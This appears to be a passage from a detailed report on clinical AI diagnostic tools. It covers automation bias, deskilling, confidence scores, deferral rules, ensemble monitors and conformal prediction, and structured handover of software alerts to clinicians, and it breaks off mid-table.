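A physician working from a written case can't examine the patient or ask a colleague, but also has no other patients waiting, so the pressures differ from those of ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* studied ordinary practice and found no sign that physicians copied the chatbot's content into their notes. A classifier could barely distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from those written without it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show what physicians do when the advice is wrong. In Nairobi's clinics, harmful advice often reached the clinician's final notes, although some clinicians might have made the same mistake without it.

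### Bleed alerts in a working radiology department

*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* summarises a prospective study by Savage and colleagues (2024) of bleed alerts in routine work. The study covered 9,954 head scans at one centre that used Aidoc's software. The review does not make the order of its paired figures clear, so the table uses the order that fits the review's statement that the software brought no significant improvement.

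| Radiologists' results | Without the software | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| Sensitivity | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Specificity | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Turnaround time | 147.1 minutes | 149.9 minutes |

The radiologists did not find significantly more bleeds with the software, and turnaround was no shorter. Their specificity was lower with it, and that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Among 1,000 scans without a bleed, they would wrongly report about seven bleeds with the software and two without it.

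Automation bias, in the sense of radiologists believing false alerts, cannot explain the false positives that the study counted. When the radiologist's report and the software agreed, the researchers treated their shared answer as correct. Neuroradiologists reviewed only the 447 scans on which the report and the software disagreed. If a radiologist believed a false alert and reported a bleed, the study therefore counted the report as correct. The false positives it did count must have come from scans that the software had not flagged.

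The study could not detect omission errors, in which a radiologist overlooks a bleed because the software gave no alert. In those cases the report and the software agreed, so the study counted the scan as normal. Its reassuring sensitivity figures therefore provide little evidence about automation bias. In a better test, experts would re-read a random sample of the scans on which the report and the software agreed.

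Alerts save little time if radiologists already open every scan quickly, which helps explain why the turnaround did not improve. An earlier study, *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, measured how long scans waited before a radiologist opened them. In the emergency department, the median wait was 14 minutes for flagged scans and 16 minutes for the others. For outpatients, it was 35 minutes for flagged scans and 326 minutes for the others, although only 39 outpatient scans were flagged.

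*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* suggests that alerts could still prevent some missed bleeds. Of 3,902 emergency scans, 176 had a confirmed bleed. The first radiologist missed 24 bleeds that at least one of the three products flagged, and a second radiologist also missed eight of these. A hospital with only one product would catch fewer. The products analysed the scans after the radiologists had read them, so the study doesn't show whether the radiologists would have believed the alerts.

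### Alarm fatigue

*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) suggests that many radiologists would not. It surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with the help of CINA, a product that detects bleeds.

| Statement | Radiologists who agreed |
|---|---|
| I trust the software when it agrees with me | 51% |
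| False alerts make me second-guess my decisions | 31% |
| False alerts are rare enough to be acceptable | 18% |
| The software shortens my reading time | 11% |
| I look less carefully after a negative result | 6% |
| I trust the software when it conflicts with my first impression | 3% |

An alert can correct a missed bleed only if it conflicts with the radiologist's first impression, and almost nobody in this survey trusted the alert in that situation. It could still help a radiologist who doubted it but checked the scan again. Doubt is reasonable when most alerts are false, as in the Danish emergency department where about one alert in five was correct. Alarm fatigue becomes dangerous when staff no longer check the scan again after an alert.

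The survey recorded opinions, so it can't show how often that happens. A hospital could measure it by tracking whether staff take longer to open correctly flagged scans after a run of false alerts. It would have to analyse late alerts separately, because several radiologists complained that the software's result sometimes arrived after they had dictated their report, when even a correct alert was of little use.

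Clinicians may also misjudge how much software affects their behaviour. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians decided how much of a drug to give to simulated patients, some of whom an AI system had wrongly classified as highly sensitive to it. Most gave these patients more doses than other patients and judged the drug more effective for them. Physicians who considered the system unreliable were influenced as much as the rest. More clinicians may therefore look less carefully after a negative result than the 6% who admitted to it.

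### Which remedies work?

Among the proposed remedies, showing clinicians the software's confidence has the most direct experimental support. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained serious planted errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

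The rating averaged the judgments of three models from different families, so the physicians were in effect getting a second opinion. The benefit might be smaller if the program rated its own advice. Researchers had also inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, and the benefit might be smaller for errors ChatGPT makes on its own, because other models can make the same mistakes. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which helped.

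The evidence for explanations is weaker. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that they do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify, which may be why some explanations are more useful than others. A radiologist can compare a mark on a scan with the image beneath it and see within seconds that it covers a calcium deposit. A paragraph explaining why a patient probably has encephalitis may take much longer to check and can sound convincing even if it is wrong.

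Reading the case before seeing the software's output should reduce both forms of automation bias. The radiologist searches the whole scan without knowing where the software's marks are, and has their own answer to compare with them. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) recommends this where feasible but does not test it. In the ear study, which followed this order, clinicians changed far more diagnoses from wrong to right than from right to wrong. However, the study had no group that saw the software's answer first, so the order may not have been the reason.

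An independent first reading also takes time. The Munich radiologists saved 43 seconds per scan when they looked at the software's marks first, and might have saved less if they had begun by searching the scan unaided. With triage software, the first reading can't be fully independent because the radiologist knows from the alert that the software has flagged the scan for a possible bleed. The hospital could still hide the marks until the radiologist has recorded a first impression.

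Training clinicians on a tool's known errors could plausibly help because many of those errors are systematic. A hospital could show new users false alarms from thickened dura and missed bleeds along the brain's folds. The Munich study instead showed readers five correct findings before the test to build their trust. In the Pakistan trial, physicians were still misled after taking a course on language models in general. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

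These remedies can be combined, and hospitals can compare them by planting known errors in a training session. Such a test would also help explain why readers in the British X-ray study accepted more of the software's findings over ten sessions. If they had learned when the software was right, they would still reject the planted errors.

### Does using AI make doctors less skilled?

Deskilling becomes visible only when the software is off, which should also remove automation bias. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it regularly. The share of these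 examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6 percentage points.

The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period could explain the fall. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI was introduced. Doctors may have found fewer adenomas because the heavier workload left them tired or hurried. As Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor used AI, so the two groups of patients may also have differed.

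Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title, suggest that doctors had shifted their attention from spotting adenomas to tasks such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They argue that this shift is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when AI is absent or wrong. They propose regular practice with the software off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study is hypothesis-generating and call for rigorous trials.

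*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a prospective trial that followed 13 Norwegian doctors through three phases and 5,013 colonoscopies from 2021 to 2025. The table shows the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
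|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. With results adjusted for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For all 13 doctors together, the confidence interval for the unadjusted odds is compatible with a fall from 29.7% to about 26%, so a large loss of skill is unlikely but a small one is possible.

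The two studies are not directly comparable because they counted different growths. The Norwegian doctors typically performed only one or two hundred colonoscopies with AI, and three of the inexperienced ones performed 25 or fewer after the AI was removed. Several years of daily use could have a different effect.

Radiologists may be affected differently. With triage software, they still read every scan in full, so they keep practising. A diagnostic aid that marks each bleed gives them less practice at searching, and a resident who has always worked with one may never have learned to search without it. A hospital can check for this by having residents regularly read stored scans with the software off and comparing their results from year to year.

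## Confidence signals, abstention and deferral

Clinicians could catch more of the software's errors if they knew which outputs were most likely to be wrong. Software can help by attaching a confidence score to each output, or by abstaining, which means giving no answer when the software's expected reliability on a case is too low. A deferral rule sends such cases to a human instead of acting on the software's answer.

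Software that abstains needs to be judged on both its **coverage**, the share of cases it answers, and its error rate, the share of those answers that are wrong. This is because a program can usually lower its error rate by answering only the easiest cases.

### Coverage and the errors that remain

In *Incorporating algorithmic uncertainty into a clinical machine deep learning algorithm*, Yoon, Pomerantz and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 consecutive head scans from Massachusetts General Hospital to test a program that could abstain. The program estimated the probability of a bleed in each slice. It classed a scan as positive if at least three slices reached 0.9 and as negative if no more than one slice exceeded 0.6. It labelled all other scans "no prediction". The program also reacted to brain swelling and large masses, so the researchers counted a positive result as correct if the scan showed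 any urgent abnormality other than a stroke without bleeding.

| Result | Scans | With a bleed or other urgent abnormality | Deaths within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 103 | 94 | 9.5% |
| Negative | 729 | 43 | 3.0% |
| No prediction | 168 | 48 | 9.0% |

The program answered 83% of scans, and 52 of its 832 answers were wrong. This 6% error rate looks low because most scans were normal. Among the 137 answered scans with an urgent abnormality, the program missed 43 (31%), mostly small amounts of blood.

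Patients whose scans got no prediction were about as likely to die within 30 days as those with a positive result, and three times as likely as those with a negative one. This is a reason to read such scans soon, as Yoon and colleagues recommend. Nearly a third of the scans without a prediction showed artefacts or the effects of earlier surgery, so the program would often give no prediction for patients who have had brain surgery.

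### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule for deferral compares the expected harm of an error with the cost of checking. The hospital sends a case to a human if

*p* × *C* > *R*

where *p* is the probability that the software's answer is wrong, *C* is the harm an error would do and *R* is the cost of a review. Suppose a hospital considers a missed bleed as bad as 100 extra reviews. It should then review any negative result with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. False alarms do a different amount of harm, so alerts need their own threshold.

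In the invented hospital from the first section, 15 of the 897 scans without an alert contained a bleed. Suppose a confidence score divides them into 597 scans with one bleed (a risk of 0.2%) and 300 scans with 14 (4.7%). The rule accepts the first group and defers the second. If the reviewer finds every bleed, the total cost, counted in reviews, is:

- 1,500 if nobody reviews any of the scans (15 missed bleeds × 100)
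- 897 if someone reviews them all
- 400 under the rule (300 reviews and one missed bleed)

The right decision also depends on prevalence. In the earlier comparison of hospitals, a negative result was wrong 0.8% of the time at the clinic, where bleeds were rare, and 6% of the time at the trauma centre, where they were common. Without scores for individual scans, the rule would mean accepting every negative result at the clinic and reviewing every one at the trauma centre.

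If reviewers miss a fifth of the bleeds on deferred scans, a review prevents only 80% of the expected harm, and the deferral threshold rises from 1% to 1.25%. The rule also depends on calibrated probabilities. If a model's predicted risks are half the true ones, a scan given a risk of 0.8% has a true risk of 1.6%, and the hospital wrongly accepts the result. In two of the systems that Kopanitsa followed, calibration worsened within months, which would have made a deferral rule unreliable even though the models still ranked patients well.

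Siemens has built a confidence score into a prototype for detecting bleeds. The score combines how close an output is to the decision threshold with a separate measure of the model's uncertainty, and runs from 50% to 100%. In *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm*, Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues (2026) tested the prototype on 2,960 scans, 314 of which showed a bleed. It missed 20 of them. When the researchers treated results scoring below 60% as suspicious, 73 more scans needed review and the number of missed bleeds fell to 16.

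That is about one fewer missed bleed for every 18 extra reviews, which is worthwhile if a missed bleed is as bad as 100 extra reviews. The paper reports a reduction of three missed bleeds, which doesn't match its own totals. Tombach and colleagues chose the 60% cut-off after trying ten values on the same scans, all from one scanner model, so it may work less well elsewhere. The score also failed to flag 16 missed bleeds, because the prototype's confidence in those results was at least 60%.

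### Five models that check a commercial tool

Many commercial products show no confidence score, and hospitals can't access their internal workings to calculate one. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ensembled monitoring model, a check that works without that access. It consists of five neural networks of different designs, trained on 18,370 scans from a public collection to detect bleeds. The figures below come from the May 2025 preprint of the article, which *npj Digital Medicine* published that October.

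The commercial tool and the five networks analyse the same scan, and each answers "bleed" or "no bleed". The number of networks that agree with the tool determines how much confidence the radiologist should have in its output:

| Tool's output | Higher confidence | Similar confidence | Lower confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0 to 2 agree |
| No bleed | 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | none agree |

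"Similar" means the output is about as reliable as the tool's outputs usually are. When confidence is lower, the radiologist may set the output aside and read the scan without it, as usual. A negative result gets the lower-confidence warning only if all five networks disagree with it.

Fang and colleagues tested the method with an FDA-cleared tool on 2,919 scans from Stanford, of which 1,315 (45%) showed a bleed.

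| | Bleed found | Bleed missed | Correct negative | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the tool | 632 | 117 | 847 | 21 |
| At least one disagreed | 151 | 415 | 697 | 39 |

The preprint labels these counts "ICH positive" and "ICH negative", which could refer to the tool's output or to whether a bleed was actually present. They must refer to the output, because the bleeds add up to 1,315 only on that reading.

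All five networks agreed with the tool on 1,617 scans, and the tool was wrong on 138 of these (8.5%). Unanimous alerts were wrong 3% of the time, compared with 12% for unanimous negative results. In practice, a smaller share of scans show a bleed than in the study, so a negative result is more likely to be correct. The next table adjusts for this, assuming that the tool and networks perform as they did in the study on scans with a bleed and on scans without one.

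| Prevalence | Negative results that are wrong | Unanimous negative results that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 7% |
| 15% | 7% | 3% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.9% |

Unanimous agreement therefore reduces the risk of a missed bleed by more than half but doesn't remove it. The commercial tool missed 532 bleeds (40%), a far higher share than the products missed in most of the studies described earlier, perhaps because the collection contained unusually subtle bleeds. A better tool would leave fewer errors for the networks to catch.

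### Are the warnings worth the extra work?

Fang and colleagues compared the gain from reviewing lower-confidence outputs with the rate of false alarms (warnings about correct outputs). The first two columns of figures below are theirs, and the last two are counts per 1,000 scans calculated from them. The calculation is based on the assumption that the false-alarm rate is a share of all scans, which fits the published figures at all three prevalences.

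| Output and prevalence | Relative gain in accuracy | False-alarm rate | Wrong outputs flagged | Correct outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed, 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 8 | 9 |
| Bleed, 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 10 | 5 |
| Bleed, 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 11 | 1 |
| No bleed, 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 23 | 11 |
| No bleed, 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 11 | 13 |
| No bleed, 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 4 | 14 |

They conclude that warnings about alerts are worthwhile at every prevalence, but warnings about negative results are worthwhile only at a prevalence of 30%. In a Stanford HAI policy brief, members of the same team repeat that when bleeds are rare, the false alarms from warnings about negative results often outweigh the gains.

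The counts suggest a different conclusion. At 30% prevalence, warnings about alerts would flag eight false alerts and nine correct ones, which is much less impressive than 4.7% against 0.89%. At 5% prevalence, warnings about negative results would lead to 18 reviews, of which four would find missed bleeds and 14 would be unnecessary. That is worthwhile for any hospital that considers a missed bleed at least as bad as five reviews. Comparing the two percentages ignores the difference in harm between a missed bleed and an unnecessary review.

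All the gains assume that radiologists reach the right answer on every flagged scan, but a radiologist who sees a warning beside a correct alert might dismiss a real bleed. The warnings would also flag only about a fifth of the bleeds the tool missed. At 5% prevalence, for example, the tool would miss about 20 bleeds per 1,000 scans, and 16 of them would carry no warning.

Distribution shift can also affect a monitoring model. Larger networks and more training scans generally improved the results, but at 5% prevalence a set of small networks trained on 918 scans was among the best. Fang and colleagues suspect that the large networks had adapted too closely to the training collection, where 41% of scans showed a bleed. Stanford HAI also reports that the model's performance differed by patients' gender, age and race. A hospital that adopts such a model therefore has to test and monitor it too.

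### Errors that models share

Agreement between models is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. All five networks missed the same 117 of the 532 bleeds that the commercial tool missed. If each network had missed 40% of bleeds, as the tool did, and their misses had been independent, all five would have missed about 1% (0.4⁵) of the 532, or about five.

One cause is that some bleeds are hard for any program to see. The unanimous errors were mostly on scans with very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled blood. Another possible cause is shared training data. The manufacturer doesn't disclose which scans it used, so Fang and colleagues couldn't check whether they came from the same public collection. They also tested an open-source tool, retraining it on half of the collection and using the other half for the networks. This kept the scans separate, but any type of bleed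 that was rare in the collection, or that its experts had often mislabelled, would still be rare or mislabelled in both halves.

Products that use different methods can still make the same mistakes. The two stroke products in the Korean comparison worked in different ways but missed the same six blockages.

Data drift could make shared errors more common. If a new scanner smooths its images so much that thin bleeds disappear, the tool and all five networks may report "no bleed". Agreement would then rise as sensitivity fell, and radiologists would see more negative results marked "higher confidence". Fang and colleagues suggest tracking agreement over time to detect drift, but in this case rising agreement would look like an improvement.

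They propose training the networks on artificial examples of difficult scans but have not yet tried this. A hospital can also have radiologists re-read a random sample of the scans unanimously rated negative, without seeing any software output. At 10% prevalence, about one in 55 of these scans would contain a bleed, so the sample would have to be large. A hospital choosing a second product should count how many of the first product's missed bleeds the second one finds, because overall sensitivity doesn't show this.

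### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen frequency, such as 95%. For a yes-or-no question, as *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction* explains, the set can contain one answer, both or neither. The basic method works as follows:

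1. Collect calibration cases with known answers that the model has not seen in training. *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model*, a study of skin disease, used about 500.
2. Give each case a score for how badly the model did, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct answer.
3. Sort the scores and find the cut-off. With 99 cases and a target of 95%, it is the 95th smallest score.
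4. For a new case, score each possible answer in the same way and keep those at or below the cut-off.

Suppose the cut-off is 0.70. A scan with an 85% probability of a bleed scores 0.15 for "bleed" and 0.85 for "no bleed", so the set contains only "bleed". A scan with a 40% probability scores 0.60 and 0.40, so the set contains both answers and the scan goes to a radiologist. The software therefore defers every scan with a bleed probability from 30% to 70%.

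The 95% is an average over all scans, so the errors can be concentrated in one group. If 100 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, the guarantee allows 50 wrong sets, and all 50 could be missed bleeds. A set with both answers is never wrong, so if 400 scans get both, the other 600 can contain all 50 errors, an error rate of 8.3%.

In a statistics blog post, *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions*, Jessica (2024) also warns that some medical papers wrongly present the method as a measure of uncertainty for each patient. No method can guarantee that its stated error rate holds for every individual without further assumptions about the data. Conformal prediction can give separate guarantees for groups, such as scans with and without a bleed, if the hospital calibrates each group separately. For a 95% guarantee on bleeds, the hospital needs at least 19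 confirmed bleeds, and many more for a stable cut-off.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases, so drift can invalidate it. Suppose a new scanner makes a bleed look fainter, and the model's probability of a bleed falls from 40% to 10%. The prediction set shrinks from "bleed" and "no bleed" to "no bleed" alone, and the radiologist sees a confident answer that is wrong. The method gives no warning because its scores measure how well an answer fits the model's output, not whether the image is unfamiliar. Jessica points out that some newer versions can tolerate shifts, but only of kinds the user specifies in advance.

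A pure prevalence shift doesn't affect the guarantees if the hospital has calibrated the two groups separately, because it leaves the scans within each group unchanged. After a change of scanner, the hospital needs new calibration cases from that scanner.

Results from neurology are promising but limited. *Toward Clinically Trustworthy Deep Learning* (2024) used conformal prediction to separate difficult head scans from clear ones. The method flagged 6,837 of the 6,856 difficult cases and none of the clear ones. However, difficult cases made up 82% of the test set, and scans in daily practice may not divide so neatly into two groups.

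*Targeted CSF metabolomics and conformal prediction improve diagnostic accuracy* applied conformal prediction to normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain that can cause dementia and difficulty walking. At a confidence level of 91%, the model gave 27 of 35 patients with the disease a single, correct diagnosis. Six people had results that suggested a second disease. Four of them had a brain biopsy, and three of the biopsies showed signs of Alzheimer's disease. An uncertain result may therefore indicate a second disease, although three patients are far too few to establish this.

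### Learned deferral

The rules above depend only on how likely the software is to be wrong. Learned deferral also accounts for how likely the clinician is to be wrong on the same kind of case. An early example is CoDoC, which Google DeepMind (2023) described as research in a "hypothetical medical setting". It learned from past cases whether the software or the clinicians had been more reliable at each confidence score. On data from British breast screening, where two people read each mammogram, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without increasing the share of missed cancers.

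*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (2026) describes a system that can accept the software's answer, send the image to a clinician with that answer, or send the image alone. The last option is useful when the software's answer is likely to mislead the clinician. During training, the system learns to minimise the combined penalty for errors and reviews, and the penalty for a review can vary from case to case.

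*DoC* (2026) applies deferral to conversations between emergency crews and patients, where deferring means waiting for more information. After 30% of the conversation, the system's diagnosis was correct in 70% of 60 test cases, compared with 62% for a clinician with emergency medical training. By the end, the clinician was correct in 90% of cases and the system in 80%. The same clinician then reviewed how the system's answers had developed in each case and rated them helpful in 35 cases, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. One person's ratings are weak evidence, but harmful ratings in a third of cases are still a serious concern.

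Learned deferral can become outdated in more ways than a fixed rule. The patients or scanners may change, the manufacturer may update the software, or trainees may replace experienced radiologists. In the last case, the system would still send trainees the scans on which their predecessors had done better than the software. To correct this, the hospital needs recent decisions by both the software and the current staff, with confirmed diagnoses.

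### What happens to the deferred cases

Deferral improves care only if clinicians do better on the deferred cases than the software would have. Their average accuracy is a poor guide to this, because deferred cases are usually harder than average. According to *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, deferral "does not remove error but relocates it". The paper cites evidence that clinicians who knew a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model.

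*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports an experiment on abstention using 45 cases based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Abstention reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased missed diagnoses. Some clinicians may have taken the missing answer as a sign that the patient was healthy. The researchers anticipated this misunderstanding and tested participants beforehand on what a deferral meant, but that doesn't rule it out.

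Deferring some scans can also delay the reading of others. With triage software, a radiologist reads every scan anyway, so deferring a scan can only move it up the queue. In the study by Yoon and colleagues, putting the 103 positive scans first would bring forward 94 urgent cases. Adding the 168 scans without a prediction would bring forward 48 more, but the share of urgent cases among the prioritised scans would fall from 91% to 52%. If the program had abstained on half of all scans, prioritising the deferred scans would have given urgent cases very little advantage.

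With autonomous software, every deferral adds work that the hospital had planned to avoid. Suppose 30 scans arrive each hour and the one radiologist on duty can review six. If the software defers 17% of scans, about five an hour, the radiologist can keep up. If a new scanner produces more artefacts and the deferral rate rises to 25%, the radiologist receives 7.5 scans an hour. After eight hours, 12 scans are waiting, and the next patient whose scan is deferred waits two hours.

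If the deferral rate rises, the hospital could lower it by accepting less certain answers, but if drift caused the rise, those answers may be the ones that have become less reliable. It is safer to review the scans with the highest expected harm first and call in another reader. Before launch, the hospital should decide how many deferred cases its staff can handle per hour and who will take over when deferrals exceed that number.

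## What a safe handover contains, step by step

A deferred scan or an alert helps the patient only if a particular clinician knows they are responsible for the next step. Hospitals face the same problem at every change of shift, and the methods they have developed for handover between clinicians are a natural starting point for handover from software.

### Handover between clinicians

In *Am I getting an accurate picture*, Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2017) use "handover" to mean an exchange of patient information that accompanies a transfer of control or responsibility. Under the British Medical Association's definition, cited in *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the transfer can also cover some or all of the patient's care and can be temporary or permanent.

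Suppose a day doctor asks a night doctor to arrange a repeat head scan at 10 p.m. for a patient who has fallen. The information is the injury, the result of the first scan and the reason for repeating it. Control is the authority to order the scan or change the plan. Responsibility means the night doctor has to notice and act if the scan hasn't been done by 10 p.m. Information can pass without control or responsibility. If the day doctor leaves a note for "the team", everyone may read it without anyone ordering the scan.

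Many hospitals give handovers a fixed structure, such as SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A doctor phoning a stroke centre might say that a 68-year-old woman can't move her right arm (situation), was well at midnight and takes no blood thinner (background), probably has a blocked artery (assessment) and should come to the centre at once (recommendation). A variant called ISBAR begins with an introduction, in which callers identify themselves, their role and the patient.

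I-PASS has five parts:

- **Illness severity**: she is unstable and may get worse.
- **Patient summary**: her symptoms, history and test results so far.
- **Action list**: get the angiogram read and phone the stroke centre by 2:30 a.m.
- **Situation awareness and contingency plans**: if she becomes drowsy, repeat the CT scan.
- **Synthesis by receiver**: the doctor taking over repeats the main points and tasks and asks questions.

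The synthesis gives the sender a chance to hear a misunderstanding and correct it. Basic SBAR has no such step.

### How strong is the evidence for SBAR and I-PASS?

AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* reviewed studies published between 2013 and mid-2024 on structured handovers within hospital units. It found moderate-certainty evidence that I-PASS improves patients' outcomes and low-certainty evidence that SBAR does.

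*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (Starmer et al., 2014) compared 10,740 admissions at nine hospitals before and after trainee paediatricians began using the I-PASS handover program. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Spoken handovers took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before.

Injuries that better care could not have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the researchers had become worse at finding harm. But the study had no comparison group over the same period, and the fall in errors was statistically significant at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also introduced workshops, observation by senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so a hospital that adopts only the five headings can't expect the same result.

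The two randomised trials of I-PASS found no significant effect on patients' outcomes. AHRQ points out that many of the outcomes they measured, such as length of stay, are insensitive to handover errors. It raised its rating for I-PASS from low to moderate based partly on the reasonable arguments that the method makes sense in theory and that similar rules have worked in aviation.

In a German trial of 1,038 admissions to seven intensive care wards, doctors used a tablet with either an extended SBAR checklist or a checklist of unrelated items, such as insurance status. Deaths, length of stay and readmissions did not differ significantly between the two groups. AHRQ reports that only classroom studies found large improvements in how closely staff followed SBAR.

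Some reviews rate SBAR more favourably. *The use of Introduction, Situation, Background, Assessment, and Recommendation handover* reports moderate-certainty evidence of better communication skills, which are easier to demonstrate than fewer injuries. This evidence comes from observational studies, and the review reports that studies with disappointing results may have remained unpublished. According to PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017), a summary of pooled results, structured handovers pass on more information but can take longer, and staff still leave things out.

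Most of this evidence comes from shift changes, in which both clinicians work on the same ward. A stroke alert goes from an imaging program to an emergency department and often leads to a transfer to another hospital. *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition*, a narrative review, notes that direct evidence is more limited even for transfers from the emergency department to a ward. The studies therefore support a fixed structure for software messages only by analogy.

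### What is missing when the sender is software

Lynn (2019) argues in *Artificial intelligence systems for complex decision-making in acute care medicine* that passing a computer's diagnosis to the person who has to deliver the treatment is a handover and needs its own rules. He gives "Sepsis detected--severity score 20" as an example of an inadequate message. A doctor who receives it can't tell which measurements led to the score, which are getting worse, or whether treatment has helped.

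Lynn argues that such messages should be at least as detailed as a handover between two doctors, but his article doesn't test this standard. The standard suits sepsis, where no single image shows the disease, better than it suits a suspected blockage, which a radiologist can check on the angiogram within minutes.

An alert sent to a doctor's phone needs to answer the obvious questions, because the doctor can't ask the software anything. Follow-up questions often repair a poor handover between people. Moore and colleagues studied 55 telephone handovers from nurses and medical students in remote Australian clinics to doctors of the Royal Flying Doctor Service. Assessors scored each part of a call from 0 to 3 according to how much questioning or direction the caller needed, with 3 meaning very little. Callers did best at identifying the main problem (an average of 2.50) and worst at making a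 clear recommendation (2.08). The doctor on the call could make up for a missing recommendation by asking for one or proposing a plan.

A colleague can also say that they haven't checked something, whereas a program that doesn't cover an artery usually just raises no alert. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* (Conway, Hada and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that such gaps need explicit wording. Two nurses marked expressions of uncertainty in 203 artificial handover transcripts. After correction for chance, their agreement was 0.12 out of 1 for uncertainty in general, which included vague phrases such as "seems okay", and 0.40 for plain statements that something was unknown. A message about a scan should therefore name the arteries that the software did not assess, so that the reader doesn't have to infer this from a low score.

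Software also can't check that the receiver has understood. Someone can tap "acknowledge" and still mistakenly believe that the program examined every artery.

Finally, software has no professional responsibility to pass on. A night doctor takes over responsibility from the day doctor, but when software sends an alert, nobody may yet be responsible for acting on it. The hospital therefore has to decide in advance whose task that is.

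### The contents of the message

The table sets out eight items that a message needs, using invented details for a stroke alert.

| Item | Example | Mistake it helps prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and examination | Name, date of birth, hospital number; CT angiogram of the head | Acting on another patient's scan |
| Question | Is a large artery at the front of the brain blocked? | Using the result for a different question |
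| Result | Suspected blockage in the left middle cerebral artery, with a link to the images | Searching in the wrong place |
| Confidence | About three in four recent alerts here were correct | Treating the alert as a diagnosis |
| Not assessed | Arteries at the back of the brain | Assuming that they are open |
| Software version | 3.2 | Blaming the wrong version for an error |
| Time | Scan 02:00, result 02:05 | Treating an old result as new |
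| Action, person and deadline | On-call radiologist to read the angiogram by 02:15 | Assuming that someone else will act |

The confidence line is more useful if it gives the hospital's own recent record rather than a raw score, because a score of 0.62 means little to a doctor who doesn't know the threshold or the calibration. If the hospital has too few confirmed cases to calculate a reliable figure, the line should list the confidence as unknown.

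The hospital must also choose the action, because triage software is not authorised to recommend treatment. A suitable action for an alert is "read the angiogram" rather than "transfer the patient". *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a hospital alert whose designers neglected this item. It warned nurses about patients with suicidal thoughts but gave them no way to act from within the alert.

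Eight items are too many for the first line on a phone, so the patient, the suspected finding, the action and the deadline should come first, with the limits of the analysis directly below. The version number can stay in the stored record for investigators.

Software that finds nothing should still leave a visible result, or staff can't tell a completed analysis from a failed one. But if every completed analysis sent a phone alert, staff at the invented hospital from the first section would receive 897 extra messages for every 1,000 scans. A line beside the scan in the image archive would show the result without interrupting anyone. That line has to list the arteries the software didn't assess and make clear that no radiologist has read the scan yet. Otherwise, it will create the false reassurance that the FDA's letter on stroke software warned about.

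### The procedure

Even a complete message can go to someone who is asleep or busy. The next table lists the steps that turn the message into a handover, and whether each step is supported by a test or by argument.

| Step | What staff do | Support |
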